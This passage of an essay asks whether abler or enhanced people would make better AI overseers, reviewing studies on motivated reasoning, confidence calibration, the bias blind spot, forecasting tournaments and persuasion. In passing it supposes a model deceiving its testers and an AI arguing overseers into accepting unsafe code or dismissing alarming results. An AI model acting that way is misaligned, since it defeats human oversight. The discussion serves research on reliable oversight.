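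In the other version, the numbers described cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed how many had seen crime fall or rise in the following year. With the numbers arranged as above, a careless reader would conclude that the bans reduce crime, which many American liberals expect, while a careful reader would conclude that they increase it, which suits many conservatives. Swapping the headings reversed the two conclusions, so the correct one suited liberals instead. Each participant saw only one table.

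The problem is hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. Kahan and colleagues also gave everyone a nine-question numeracy test. As expected, more numerate participants did better on the skin-cream version. About 75% of the top tenth in numeracy answered it correctly, and liberals and conservatives did equally well. On the gun-ban version, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

Politics accounted for much of the difference, and the partisan gap was wider among more numerate people. Among those who got three numeracy questions right, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table about guns correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among those who got seven right, the gap was 45 points.

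The gap grew because numeracy helped mainly when the data supported a partisan's own side. When the data showed that a ban increased crime, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to recognise this. When the data showed that a ban reduced crime, highly numerate liberals had a 32-point advantage over less numerate ones. On unwelcome data, the advantage was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, too little to distinguish from zero. So numeracy didn't make either side worse at reading unwelcome data. More numerate partisans made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes favoured their own side.

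Kahan and colleagues compared two explanations of why the public argues about settled facts. One is that people don't understand the science, in which case better reasoners should agree more. The other is that people protect their standing in a group. An ordinary citizen's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on crime, but someone whose opinion conflicts with their group's can lose friends, trust and even work. Believing what the group believes can therefore be rational for an individual, although it is disastrous when everybody does so. On this account, numerate partisans accepted their first impression of the data when it suited their side and did the arithmetic when it didn't. Less numerate partisans had the same motive to check an unwelcome impression but were less able to find anything wrong with it.

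In an earlier experiment by Kahan, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were also more selective about which evidence they credited. That evidence contained no numbers, and its political meaning was easy to miss, so reflective readers were more likely to notice which side it helped. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* describes a similar pattern in surveys about climate change, stem cells and evolution, where opposing partisans differ most when they are reflective. But such surveys can't establish the cause, because reflective people may also have read more of what their own side writes.

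### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) report in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* that one independent team, in Australia, had reproduced the result, six had failed to, and three had found mixed results. One of the failures was *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, in which 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans interpreted the tables about equally well, so there was no partisan bias for numeracy to increase, even though Americans were arguing about these topics at the time.

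Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied that many of the failed replications used small samples of whoever was available, and that the effect should appear in a sample that represents ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits people at random from American households, after one of the original researchers agreed that it was representative enough. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 people, using the same four numbers as the original study. Each participant saw a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

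People were 9.3 points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics. But numeracy helped by almost the same amount whether the correct answer was agreeable (0.111 on the researchers' scale) or disagreeable (0.110). The interaction, which measures how much numeracy changes the effect of politics, was 0.002, whereas in Kahan's experiment it was large and positive. On gun control, the topic Kahan had used, the result leaned the other way: politics shifted the less numerate half by 19 points and the more numerate half by 2. Only the result on taxation resembled Kahan's, and it could have been due to chance.

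Part of this disagreement comes from the size of the studies. Kahan and colleagues estimated that the partisan gap was 20 points wider among numerate people, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been as low as 4. A study needs about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the partisan gaps of its more and less numerate halves, and about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Only some of Kahan's 1,111 participants saw the gun problem, and experiments of that size can produce a striking result by luck. The pooled result of Stagnaro and colleagues is more precise and deserves more weight, but their gun-control result by itself is no more precise than Kahan's because only about a fifth of their sample saw that table.

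Even so, the larger study gives little support to the hope that more able people are fairer. Numerate participants were more accurate on both sides, but on average across the five topics, they favoured their own politics as strongly as everyone else did.

### Wishes and prior beliefs

Another possible explanation for the original result is that people trusted what they already believed, rather than protecting an identity, and that better reasoners relied on those beliefs more.

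Relying on prior beliefs is often sensible. Two engineers might disagree about a safety method because their past experience differs, leaving one 90% sure that it works and the other 10% sure. A new test then gives a result that is three times as likely if the method fails as if it works. The first engineer's odds that the method works fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and the second's fall from 1:9 to 1:27, or about 4%. They still disagree, even though both gave the evidence the same weight and neither let a wish affect the calculation. An observer who saw only their conclusions might accuse both of motivated reasoning.

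The table problem is a little different because people had to say what the numbers showed, not whether gun bans work. But prior beliefs can still affect how carefully someone checks. A shopper will reread the receipt if bread and milk come to £400, but not if they come to £4. If numerate people are quicker to notice that a result looks odd, they will catch more of the mistakes that lead to surprising answers and miss more of those that lead to expected ones.

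Studies that tried to separate the effects of wishes and prior beliefs conflict. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured what participants already believed about the policy. Participants' accuracy was 6 points higher when the correct answer matched their prior belief, and still 8 points higher when it matched their politics. Numeracy did not change either effect, so the data supported neither explanation of why able people should be more biased. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 adults recruited online and did not find Kahan's effect when they grouped people by political identity. They did find it when they grouped people by their earlier opinion of gun control, which fits the explanation based on prior beliefs. Accuracy was 75% higher when they showed the same data on number lines instead of in tables, whether or not the data suited the reader.

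The distinction between honest mistakes and motivated reasoning matters because more evidence will eventually correct an honest mistake, but someone who needs a conclusion to be true can keep finding fault with the evidence. In AI research, it may be impossible for an outsider to tell which is happening. Someone who has spent three years on a method for detecting deception in models believes it works and has reasons to, but would also be miserable if it didn't.

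### Telling true news from false

A much larger body of data comes from experiments in which people judge whether news headlines are true. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) combined the raw data from 31 such experiments in the United States, covering 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people. Participants were right about 68% of the time. The researchers used cognitive reflection to measure analytical thinking and classified each headline by how well it suited the participant's party.

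They analysed the judgements with signal detection theory, which measures discrimination (how well a person tells true headlines from false ones) separately from response bias (how readily the person says "true", whatever the headline). A simple percentage mixes the two. Setting a smoke alarm to go off more easily, for example, changes its response bias but not its discrimination, because it goes off more often for both fires and burnt toast.

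In the theory, every headline gives the reader some impression of truthfulness, which is stronger on average for true headlines. The reader calls a headline true if that impression exceeds some threshold. Discrimination is the difference between the average impressions from true and false headlines, measured in standard deviations, and response bias depends on the threshold.

Discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, averaged 1.19, and analytical thinking raised it by 0.66, a large improvement. Analytical people were also more inclined to call any headline false (−0.19). People were more willing to call headlines true if the headlines suited their politics (0.29), but were not clearly better at telling which of those headlines were true. This political bias was stronger in analytical people (0.16), as the motivated reflection hypothesis predicts.

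Before turning these figures into error rates, one has to know what a unit means. Sultan and colleagues divided the scores for analytical thinking and political fit by two standard deviations, so each figure gives the effect of moving from one standard deviation below average to one above. Write *A* for analytical thinking and *C* for how congenial the headline is, with −½ for one standard deviation below average and +½ for one above. Leaving out two small effects that could be zero, and holding age, party and the rest at their averages, discrimination *d* and response bias *b* are:

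*d* = 1.19 + 0.66*A*

*b* = −0.03 − 0.19*A* + 0.29*C* + 0.16*AC*

The chance that a person calls a true headline true is Φ(*b* + *d*/2), and the chance that they call a false headline true is Φ(*b* − *d*/2), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For an analytical person reading an unwelcome headline, *A* is ½ and *C* is −½, so *d* is 1.52 and *b* is −0.31. If the headline is true, the person calls it true with probability Φ(0.45), or 67%, and is wrong the other 33% of the time. The same sums give the other error rates:

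| Mistake | Less analytical reader | More analytical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a welcome falsehood | 40% | 24% |
| Believing an unwelcome falsehood | 32% | 14% |
| Rejecting a welcome truth | 27% | 21% |
| Rejecting an unwelcome truth | 35% | 33% |

These figures are rough, but they clearly show that the analytical reader makes fewer mistakes of every kind, with an error rate about ten percentage points lower on average. The improvement on unwelcome truths, however, is almost zero. The pattern is much the same when an average reader is compared with one two standard deviations above average. Belief in welcome falsehoods falls from about 32% to 18%, while rejection of unwelcome truths falls only from about 34% to 32%.

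General suspicion contributes more to the result in the last row than motivated reflection does. If analytical people had no extra favouritism towards their own side, they would reject 31% of unwelcome truths, against 36% for less analytical people. If they kept the favouritism but were no more suspicious of news in general, the figures would be 29% and 38%. Someone who is slightly more suspicious of all news will reject some true news, particularly unwelcome news that they were already close to rejecting.

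An overseer's worst mistake is often to reject an unwelcome truth, such as a valid warning that a nearly finished model is deceiving its testers. The suspicion may not carry over to that case, because a suspicious overseer would presumably doubt reassurances about the model as well as warnings. The favouritism seems more likely to carry over.

Sultan and colleagues advise caution about motivated reflection because the effect is small and large studies designed to find it have not done so. Some of the underlying favouritism may also come from familiarity, since people have usually seen more of the news that suits them, and familiar headlines feel true. The improvement in telling true headlines from false ones is much better established. Education brought no clear improvement, so people do not seem to gain whatever cognitive reflection measures here simply by spending longer at university.

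### Harder questions

The headlines were fairly easy, and anyone with a calculator can check the answer to the table problem. *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with harder questions. In it, 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom took a 16-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Most of the questions were about immigration, climate change, inequality, or a mixture of science and public health. One question in the British version was whether Muslims make up more than 20% of the population. They do not, so the correct answer was unwelcome to people who thought there was too much immigration. The researchers identified each person's leanings from their opinions on that topic rather than from their party.

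The average score was 50.5%, about what people would get by tossing a coin. Participants scored 18 percentage points higher when the correct answer suited their views than when it did not. Those with higher ability did better on both kinds of question. Each extra puzzle solved on a 12-puzzle IQ test was associated with about one more percentage point on the quiz, and each of four steps up in education with a little under two. Someone at the top of both scales would therefore score about 20 points higher than someone at the bottom, roughly the same as the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers. But overall, people with high IQ scores favoured their own views as much as people with low scores did.

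The overall figure combines topics with different results. Each step up in education went with a gap 4.5 points narrower on immigration but 4.1 points wider on science. Higher IQ narrowed the gap on inequality and had no clear effect on the other topics. Cefala and colleagues had not predicted these differences, and an occasional fluke is likely among eight such comparisons, but the two education results were too strong to dismiss easily. The researchers think the gap widened on science because abler people tended to hold firmer views on that topic, though not on the others, and so had more reason to defend them.

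On some of the science questions, the correct answer went against mainstream opinion. A well-educated person who is used to siding with the experts, and is usually right to do so, could get those questions wrong. AI overseers will mostly be well-educated people judging claims in the field they care about most, so the science result is the most worrying of the topic results for the proposal.

*Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity*, a report of several studies, also links ability to stronger feelings, here about political opponents. Disliking opponents is different from misreading evidence, but it gives people a motive to misread it. "Ability" covers several things, as the contrast in the title shows, and a treatment that raised IQ without making people more reflective could have different effects from the ones that Sultan and colleagues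 describe.

Cefala and colleagues then let participants retake the quiz with a report beside each question, which they knew gave the correct answer 75% of the time. Someone who was right only half the time should nearly always have followed the report, but participants changed only 31% of the answers that it contradicted. Those with higher IQ scores changed more. Participants were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to give up answers that suited their views than answers that didn't, and on one topic, science, this difference tended to grow with IQ.

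The 18-point gap is much larger than others have found. The economists Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat estimated a gap of about 2 points on an easier quiz about political news. Cefala and colleagues infer that harder questions bring more motivated reasoning. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differed in country, topic and method, but a harder quiz should produce a larger gap even if people are equally biased, because they have to guess more often. For example, someone might pick the answer they like 60% of the time when they have to guess. Their guesses would be right 60% of the time when the truth is welcome and 40% when it is not, a gap of 20 points. If they knew nine answers in ten, the gap over the whole quiz would be 2 points. If they knew only one in ten, it would be 18.

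Higher ability should help with this, because a more able person knows more of the answers and guesses less. But employers give more able people harder questions. If enhanced researchers could answer everything that puzzles today's experts, they would move on to questions they couldn't answer, and would have to guess again.

Cefala and colleagues also found a narrower gap among people who had more trust in institutions such as the news media, the education system and scientists. If trust itself reduces the bias, an AI company might get fairer judgements by treating people well when they bring bad news, without changing anyone's brain. But a survey can't establish that trust has this effect, and an overseer who trusts their employer may be too ready to believe its reassurances.

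### Fairness as a separate trait

Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, tested motivated reflection directly. They asked 504 people in the United Kingdom to rate 4,963 news messages and measured their cognitive reflection and inhibitory control (the ability to suppress an automatic response). Participants favoured congenial messages on both political and non-political topics, and cognitive control made little difference. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to be associated with slightly less bias than with slightly more, the opposite of what motivated reflection predicts. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

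Higher ability was associated with much more bias in Kahan's experiment, no difference in bias in Stagnaro and colleagues' attempt to repeat it, slightly more bias about American headlines and probably slightly less about British messages. In the quiz, the relationship depended on the topic. These studies measured different abilities and different biases, which accounts for some of the variation. But if ability strongly increased or reduced bias, studies with thousands of participants should show effects in the same direction. The most plausible conclusion is that the effect is usually small, with exceptions where abler people care more about the answer than others do.

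The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reached a similar view in their work on myside bias, the tendency to evaluate and gather evidence in favour of one's own opinions. According to *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026), the three argue that biased reasoning operates independently of general intelligence. If they are right, IQ tests don't measure fairness at all, and overseers chosen for a high IQ would be no fairer than people chosen by lottery.

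Stolp and colleagues tried to measure fairness directly. They gave Germans a set of true and false claims about climate and energy, and another about migration and domestic security. The correct response supported a left-wing position for some claims and a right-wing position for others. A person's bias was the difference in their accuracy between the two kinds of claim. In samples of 446 and 1,359 people, this bias was distinct from education and political knowledge. People who were biased on one issue were somewhat more likely to be biased on the other, so bias seems to be partly a lasting trait.

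If fairness is a trait that tests can measure but IQ scores don't capture, a company could screen current applicants for it. Kahan and colleagues allow that some people may have a disposition that protects them from politically motivated reasoning. They think it is rare and distinct from numeracy, cognitive reflection and scientific literacy. An enhancement that raised only those three abilities would not provide it.

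### From partisans to overseers

Most of this research concerns party politics, but an AI overseer would face different temptations. An overseer might have staked a career on a method, need a grant renewed, or own shares in the company whose model they are judging. None of the studies tested people with such interests. In the quiz, a participant could lose at most about a euro on a question.

Kahan and colleagues think that the conditions for their effect are rare. Americans are not split along party lines over whether antibiotics work, and on questions like that, people with higher ability use it to get closer to the truth. Much of an overseer's routine checking is probably similar. A reviewer deciding whether an AI agent's code contains a bug usually has no reason to prefer either answer, so the better guide is the skin-cream problem, where numeracy helped a great deal.

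A decision about whether to release a model is closer to the gun ban. The theory of identity protection depends on citizens losing nothing by being wrong, whereas an overseer may lose something. But an overseer's incentives can still favor the wrong decision. Suppose a reviewer would lose $200,000 on shares if a launch were delayed, and thinks that wrongly approving the model has a 1% chance of ending their career, at a personal cost of $5 million. The expected personal cost of a wrong approval is $50,000, a quarter of the cost of the delay, however much harm the approval might do to everyone else. Greater intelligence would not change those amounts, and would make it easier to think of respectable reasons for going ahead.

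Experts with a favourite theory may have a similar problem even when no money is involved. Cefala and colleagues suggest that deep expertise can strengthen people's motive to reach conclusions that fit their identity. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed expert forecasts for 20 years and found them less accurate than simple statistical extrapolation. This is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because forecasters can be wrong for many other reasons. Borghi and colleagues observed bias on non-political topics, which is better evidence that the problem extends beyond party loyalty.

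The studies also differ in how closely their questions resemble the hard, ambiguous ones in alignment research. Stolp and colleagues chose claims that were clearly true or false, and the headlines in most of the experiments that Sultan and colleagues combined had already been vetted by fact-checkers or published by respectable newspapers. The table problem is difficult but not ambiguous. The quiz comes closest, because participants knew so little that they were mostly guessing, and it produced the largest bias of the recent studies. Even so, the researchers could look up the answer to every question, whereas an alignment researcher judging whether two tests for deception share a hidden weakness can't look up the answer, and nobody can check it afterwards. If motivated reasoning keeps increasing as questions get harder, as it did from easy quizzes to hard ones, it should be worst on questions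 like this.

This result is somewhat encouraging for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose plan needs people who are better at rejecting alignment schemes that would fail. A researcher's own faulty scheme is a good example of a welcome falsehood, and readers two standard deviations higher in analytical thinking believed fewer welcome falsehoods, 24% against 40%. But that reduction is less than half, and it was measured with headlines, where the truth is known. In the earlier example with 1,000 schemes, the researcher had to cut the share of failing schemes accepted to a tenth. Larger gains in ability might reduce belief in welcome falsehoods further.

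An experimenter could test this directly and cheaply by giving AI researchers the original four numbers, relabelled as counts of models that passed or failed a safety evaluation after training with one of two methods. Half the participants would see a table that favoured the method they work on, and half would see a table that counted against it. Participants would also take a reasoning test, so the experimenter could check whether the highest scorers were any better than their colleagues at interpreting unfavourable evidence about their own work. Detecting a 20-point difference would again take about 800 people, or fewer if each researcher judged several tables.

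## Test whether abler people know when they are wrong

A researcher who favours their own ideas could still be safe to rely on if they knew how much to distrust their own judgement. Someone who knows that nine in ten of their favourite ideas fail will want more evidence before acting on the next one, even if they can't help liking it.

The proposal depends on this kind of self-knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people who succeed whenever they expect to, and in *Why would making humans smarter help?* they add that such people would not be systematically underconfident either. The second condition matters because a researcher can avoid overconfidence by doubting every scheme, but that doesn't help anyone choose one. The proposal needs people who are sometimes nearly certain that a scheme will work, and who are almost always right when they are.

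### Scoring confidence

Researchers often grade probability judgements with the Brier score:

Brier score = Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability a person gave to an outcome, *o* is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. People get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

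Suppose that four reviewers each judge 100 yes-or-no claims about the safety of AI systems:

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 95% every time | 70 | 0.545 |
| Calibrated | 70% every time | 70 | 0.42 |
| Calibrated and discerning | 90% on half the claims, 50% on the rest | 45 and 25 | 0.34 |
| Guessing | 50% every time | 50 | 0.50 |

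Three of the reviewers are right equally often. The overconfident one still scores worse than the guesser, because each mistake made at 95% confidence carries a penalty of 1.805 points. The discerning reviewer is the most useful, because a company could send only the 50 doubtful claims for a second opinion.

### Seeing one's own biases

People who underrate their own biases have little reason to correct for them. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see biases more readily in others than in oneself. Stanovich and West, who regard fairness as independent of intelligence, studied it with Meserve in 2012. They described reasoning errors to people, such as judging a decision by its outcome, and asked how prone they and the average person were to each one. Participants rated themselves less prone than the average person to every error. They also reported their scores on the SAT, the American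 university entrance test, and completed measures of cognitive reflection, need for cognition and open-mindedness. People who scored higher on any of these four measures tended to have a larger blind spot, although they were generally no less biased on tasks that tested for these errors.

West and his co-authors wrote that most biases decrease with ability and that the blind spot is unusual. According to *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a magazine piece headed "Why smart people are stupid" took the finding more broadly, to mean that clever people are more prone to bias in general. The decrease in most biases is modest, however. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and performance on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at about 0.20 to 0.35.

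Self-reported exam scores are a weak measure of ability, because people who underestimate their biases may also overstate their scores. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, therefore gave Americans and Canadians a short reasoning test. In one experiment, 653 people rated how prone they and the average participant were to seven biases, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the average participant 4.73 and themselves 4.20, and the gap between the two ratings is the blind spot. In another, 404 people rated six biases after doing tasks that revealed whether they had them. The correlation between ability and the size of the blind spot was 0.20 in both experiments. With that correlation, people with an IQ of 130 would on average have a larger blind spot than about 66% of the population.

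Not every study has found this link. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier study by Scopelliti and others, in which the blind spot was unrelated to verbal SAT scores and slightly smaller among people with high mathematics scores. The link also took a different form in each of Mandel and colleagues' own two experiments. In the larger one, abler people rated themselves as less biased but rated others much as everyone else did. In the smaller one, they rated themselves like everyone else but rated others as more biased.

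The wording of the questions may partly explain the blind spot. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias, and were then asked whether the average participant shows it. Logically, they should say yes, but the description implies nothing definite about their own bias. Mandel and colleagues think this accounts for much of the blind spot. If abler people paid closer attention to the description, that could also explain why they rated others as more biased.

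People who think they are less biased than average are sometimes right. In the smaller experiment, abler people were less biased on three of the six tasks, such as ignoring an irrelevant number when making an estimate. But their better performance did not explain their larger blind spot, and people who claimed to be unusually free of a particular bias showed less of it on only one of the six tasks. Using one task per bias is a crude measure that could miss a modest degree of insight. Still, these experiments give an employer no reason to believe applicants, however clever, who say they are aware of their biases.

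### Who forecasts well

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence than self-ratings because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The largest dataset comes from a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, started in 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 members of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA chose the 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on 31 January 2012. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed.

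The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.30, against 0.53 for someone who always gave every outcome the same probability. The 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years, so luck did not produce the differences between forecasters.

The correlations below show how strongly each factor went with accuracy. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in accuracy that the factor accounts for by itself:

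| Factor | Correlation with accuracy | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent updating | 0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 | 9% |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 | 1% |

The shares overlap, so they can't simply be added together. All the factors combined account for about 41%.

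The evidence of causation is strongest for teamwork and training, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Team members, in groups of about 15, shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning. Training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. If half the forecasters worked in teams, a correlation of 0.30 means that team members were about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than people working alone. An extra standard deviation of intelligence was associated with an improvement of only 0.22 standard deviations. Assuming that the forecasters' IQs had a standard deviation of 10 points, joining a team was equivalent to about 27 extra IQ points. A gain of 7 points, roughly the most that embryo selection offers today, would be equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations of accuracy.

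The figure for updating is inflated because people who revise a forecast shortly before a question closes have seen more news than those who answered months earlier. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast, the benefit of updating disappeared, while the other factors still mattered. Abler people also updated more often, so some of the benefit attributed to updating is due to ability.

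The sample also understates the importance of intelligence. Every forecaster had a degree, and they did about as well as MIT students on a test of cognitive reflection. Intelligence can't explain much of the difference between people who vary little in it. If the forecasters' IQs were two-thirds as spread out as the general population's, the correlation across the whole population would be about 0.32, and intelligence would explain about 10% of the variance. But employers already choose AI overseers from among able people, so the figure for able people is more relevant to them.

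The best 2% in the first year became known as superforecasters and then worked together in elite teams. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers (2015) credits their success to ability, skill at the task, motivation and good working conditions, and calls them "partly discovered and partly created".

### Being right and knowing it

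A good Brier score can come from knowing more answers or from knowing which answers to doubt. In the tournament, Brier scores correlated at 0.89 with the share of days on which a person's forecast was on the correct side of 50%, so good forecasters differed from bad ones mostly in how often they were right. More intelligent people could therefore have scored better almost entirely because they were right more often, with little or no improvement in knowing which answers to doubt.

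The best evidence that ability improves the probability estimates themselves comes from a survey of 3,946 people over 50 in England, who estimated their chances of living to certain ages. Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, compared these estimates with official life tables, allowing for differences in health and lifestyle. People with higher IQs made substantially smaller errors, and their answers were less erratic.

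Dawson then used genetic variants linked to IQ to test whether ability was the cause, and found the same result. This method, called Mendelian randomisation, relies on the element of chance in which variants a child inherits. In the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, he says that lower ability "may causally contribute" to biased assessments. He is right to be cautious, because he did not compare siblings, so some of the apparent effect may come from growing up in a more educated home.

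This supports the proposal, but only up to a point. Estimating one's chance of reaching 85 depends largely on knowing how long people usually live and being comfortable with percentages. A person could do it well and still be unable to tell which of their own theories are wrong. In the quiz by Cefala and colleagues, people with higher IQ scores were more willing to change an answer when a fairly reliable report contradicted it, which is closer to what an overseer needs. In the modafinil trials, the drug kept tired people alert but led them to overrate their work, which shows that better performance can come with worse self-knowledge. Ability probably helps people attach sensible probabilities to familiar questions, but nobody has shown that it makes them reliable judges of their own new ideas.

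### The record on AI

Able judges have found the speed of AI progress hard to predict. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

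In an older tournament, held in 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other threats. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI did reach that standard. Treated as answers to a yes-or-no question, those forecasts have Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.50.

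The climate questions suggest that greater knowledge of AI was not why the experts beat the superforecasters on AI. Experts thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They expected faster progress than superforecasters did in all three fields, but this was an advantage only in AI. AI researchers have also made large errors about AI, despite their knowledge. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standard. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

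Feedback seems to explain more. Todd also underestimated progress. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new trends. He also failed to see that on many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025, after seeing more results, and says his forecasts then improved. Shorter-term forecasts had less room to go wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was about 20 points too low.

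Superforecasters may even have learned the wrong lesson from their earlier feedback. A rule that predicted no change did well in the 2022 tournament, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Someone who has spent years being right about such questions will probably expect little change from AI too. Neither superforecasters nor experts beat a formula that extended the current trend.

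A defender of enhancement can fairly reply that a contest between superforecasters and AI experts is weak evidence about ability. Superforecasters earned the title by predicting world affairs, not by scoring well on IQ tests, and AI experts are presumably very able too. If the four AI questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would occur. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, so a single wrong guess about that could explain every miss. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, while members of the educated public were 1.82 standard deviations behind the typical participant.

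The reply is strong, so the record should not count as evidence that able people forecast badly. But it does count against the idea that today's most able judges can tell when their usual methods have stopped working. They could have expressed uncertainty by giving rapid progress higher probabilities, but most didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with how dangerous people thought AI and other threats would be by 2100, so picking the most accurate forecasters would not settle the dispute about AI risk.

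### Problems that come only once

Mellers and colleagues cite two conditions that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set for acquiring skill: an environment regular enough to learn from, and opportunities to practise. Much routine checking of AI meets both. A company can plant known bugs in code, ask reviewers how confident they are that each piece is sound, and show them their Brier scores the same afternoon. Large groups already do well under such conditions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts, in which collective predictions generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

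AI systems also do well at this. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to learn how AI performance declines on less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Enhanced people's calibration might also decline on such questions, yet it would be most valuable on questions for which neither humans nor machines have a track record.

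Aligning a superintelligence is such a question if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a failure would kill everyone. An examiner would have to see about 300 of someone's near-certain judgements in a row prove correct to be 95% confident that such judgements are wrong less than 1% of the time. Researchers could build that record on weaker AI systems, but not on the superintelligence itself.

One result from the forecasting tournament suggests that ability is more useful when people have had little practice. Scores on a test of visual reasoning correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had proposed beforehand that such a decline would mean practice reduces the advantage of intelligence. If so, the advantage should be larger on a problem that nobody can practise. But the later questions may have been different, and even the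 early correlation accounts for only 5% of the variation in accuracy.

Calibration learned on ordinary problems would carry over to overseeing AI only if it were a trait of the person rather than a skill tied to a field. The tournament provides some evidence that it is a trait, since people who forecast well on one region or type of question tended to forecast well on others. But all the questions concerned world affairs and closed within 14 months. The superforecasters' record on AI suggests that habits suited to one field can mislead in another.

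Practice would also have to include failures that look like successes, because alchemists failed often and still fooled themselves. Researchers could practise on models in which colleagues may have hidden a flaw, say how confident they are that each model is safe, and then find out whether it is. That would teach useful caution, but colleagues can only hide flaws they have thought of.

A researcher would also need to notice that the new problem is unlike the old ones and lower their confidence by the right amount. Suppose that when they feel 95% sure, they are right 95% of the time about ordinary models but only 70% of the time about a superintelligence. They would approve a scheme believing the risk was 5% when it was 30%, and their long record of excellent Brier scores would make colleagues less likely to object.

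## Test whether abler people resist persuasion by AI

Some of an overseer's mistakes will come from the AI they are judging, because it can argue that its code is safe, that an alarming test result was a fluke, or that a delay would lead to deaths. Cleverer people are often harder to talk into something false, but their cleverness also helps them follow the argument that misleads them.

### Taking a message in and accepting it

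In the 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. Reception means taking a message in, by paying attention to it and understanding it. Yielding means accepting what it says. In its simplest form, his theory is a single multiplication:

chance of influence = chance of reception × chance of yielding after reception

Greater ability should raise the first chance and lower the second, since an able person follows more of an argument but also finds more of its flaws. The overall effect depends on the message, as these invented figures show:

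| Message | Person | Reception | Yielding | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
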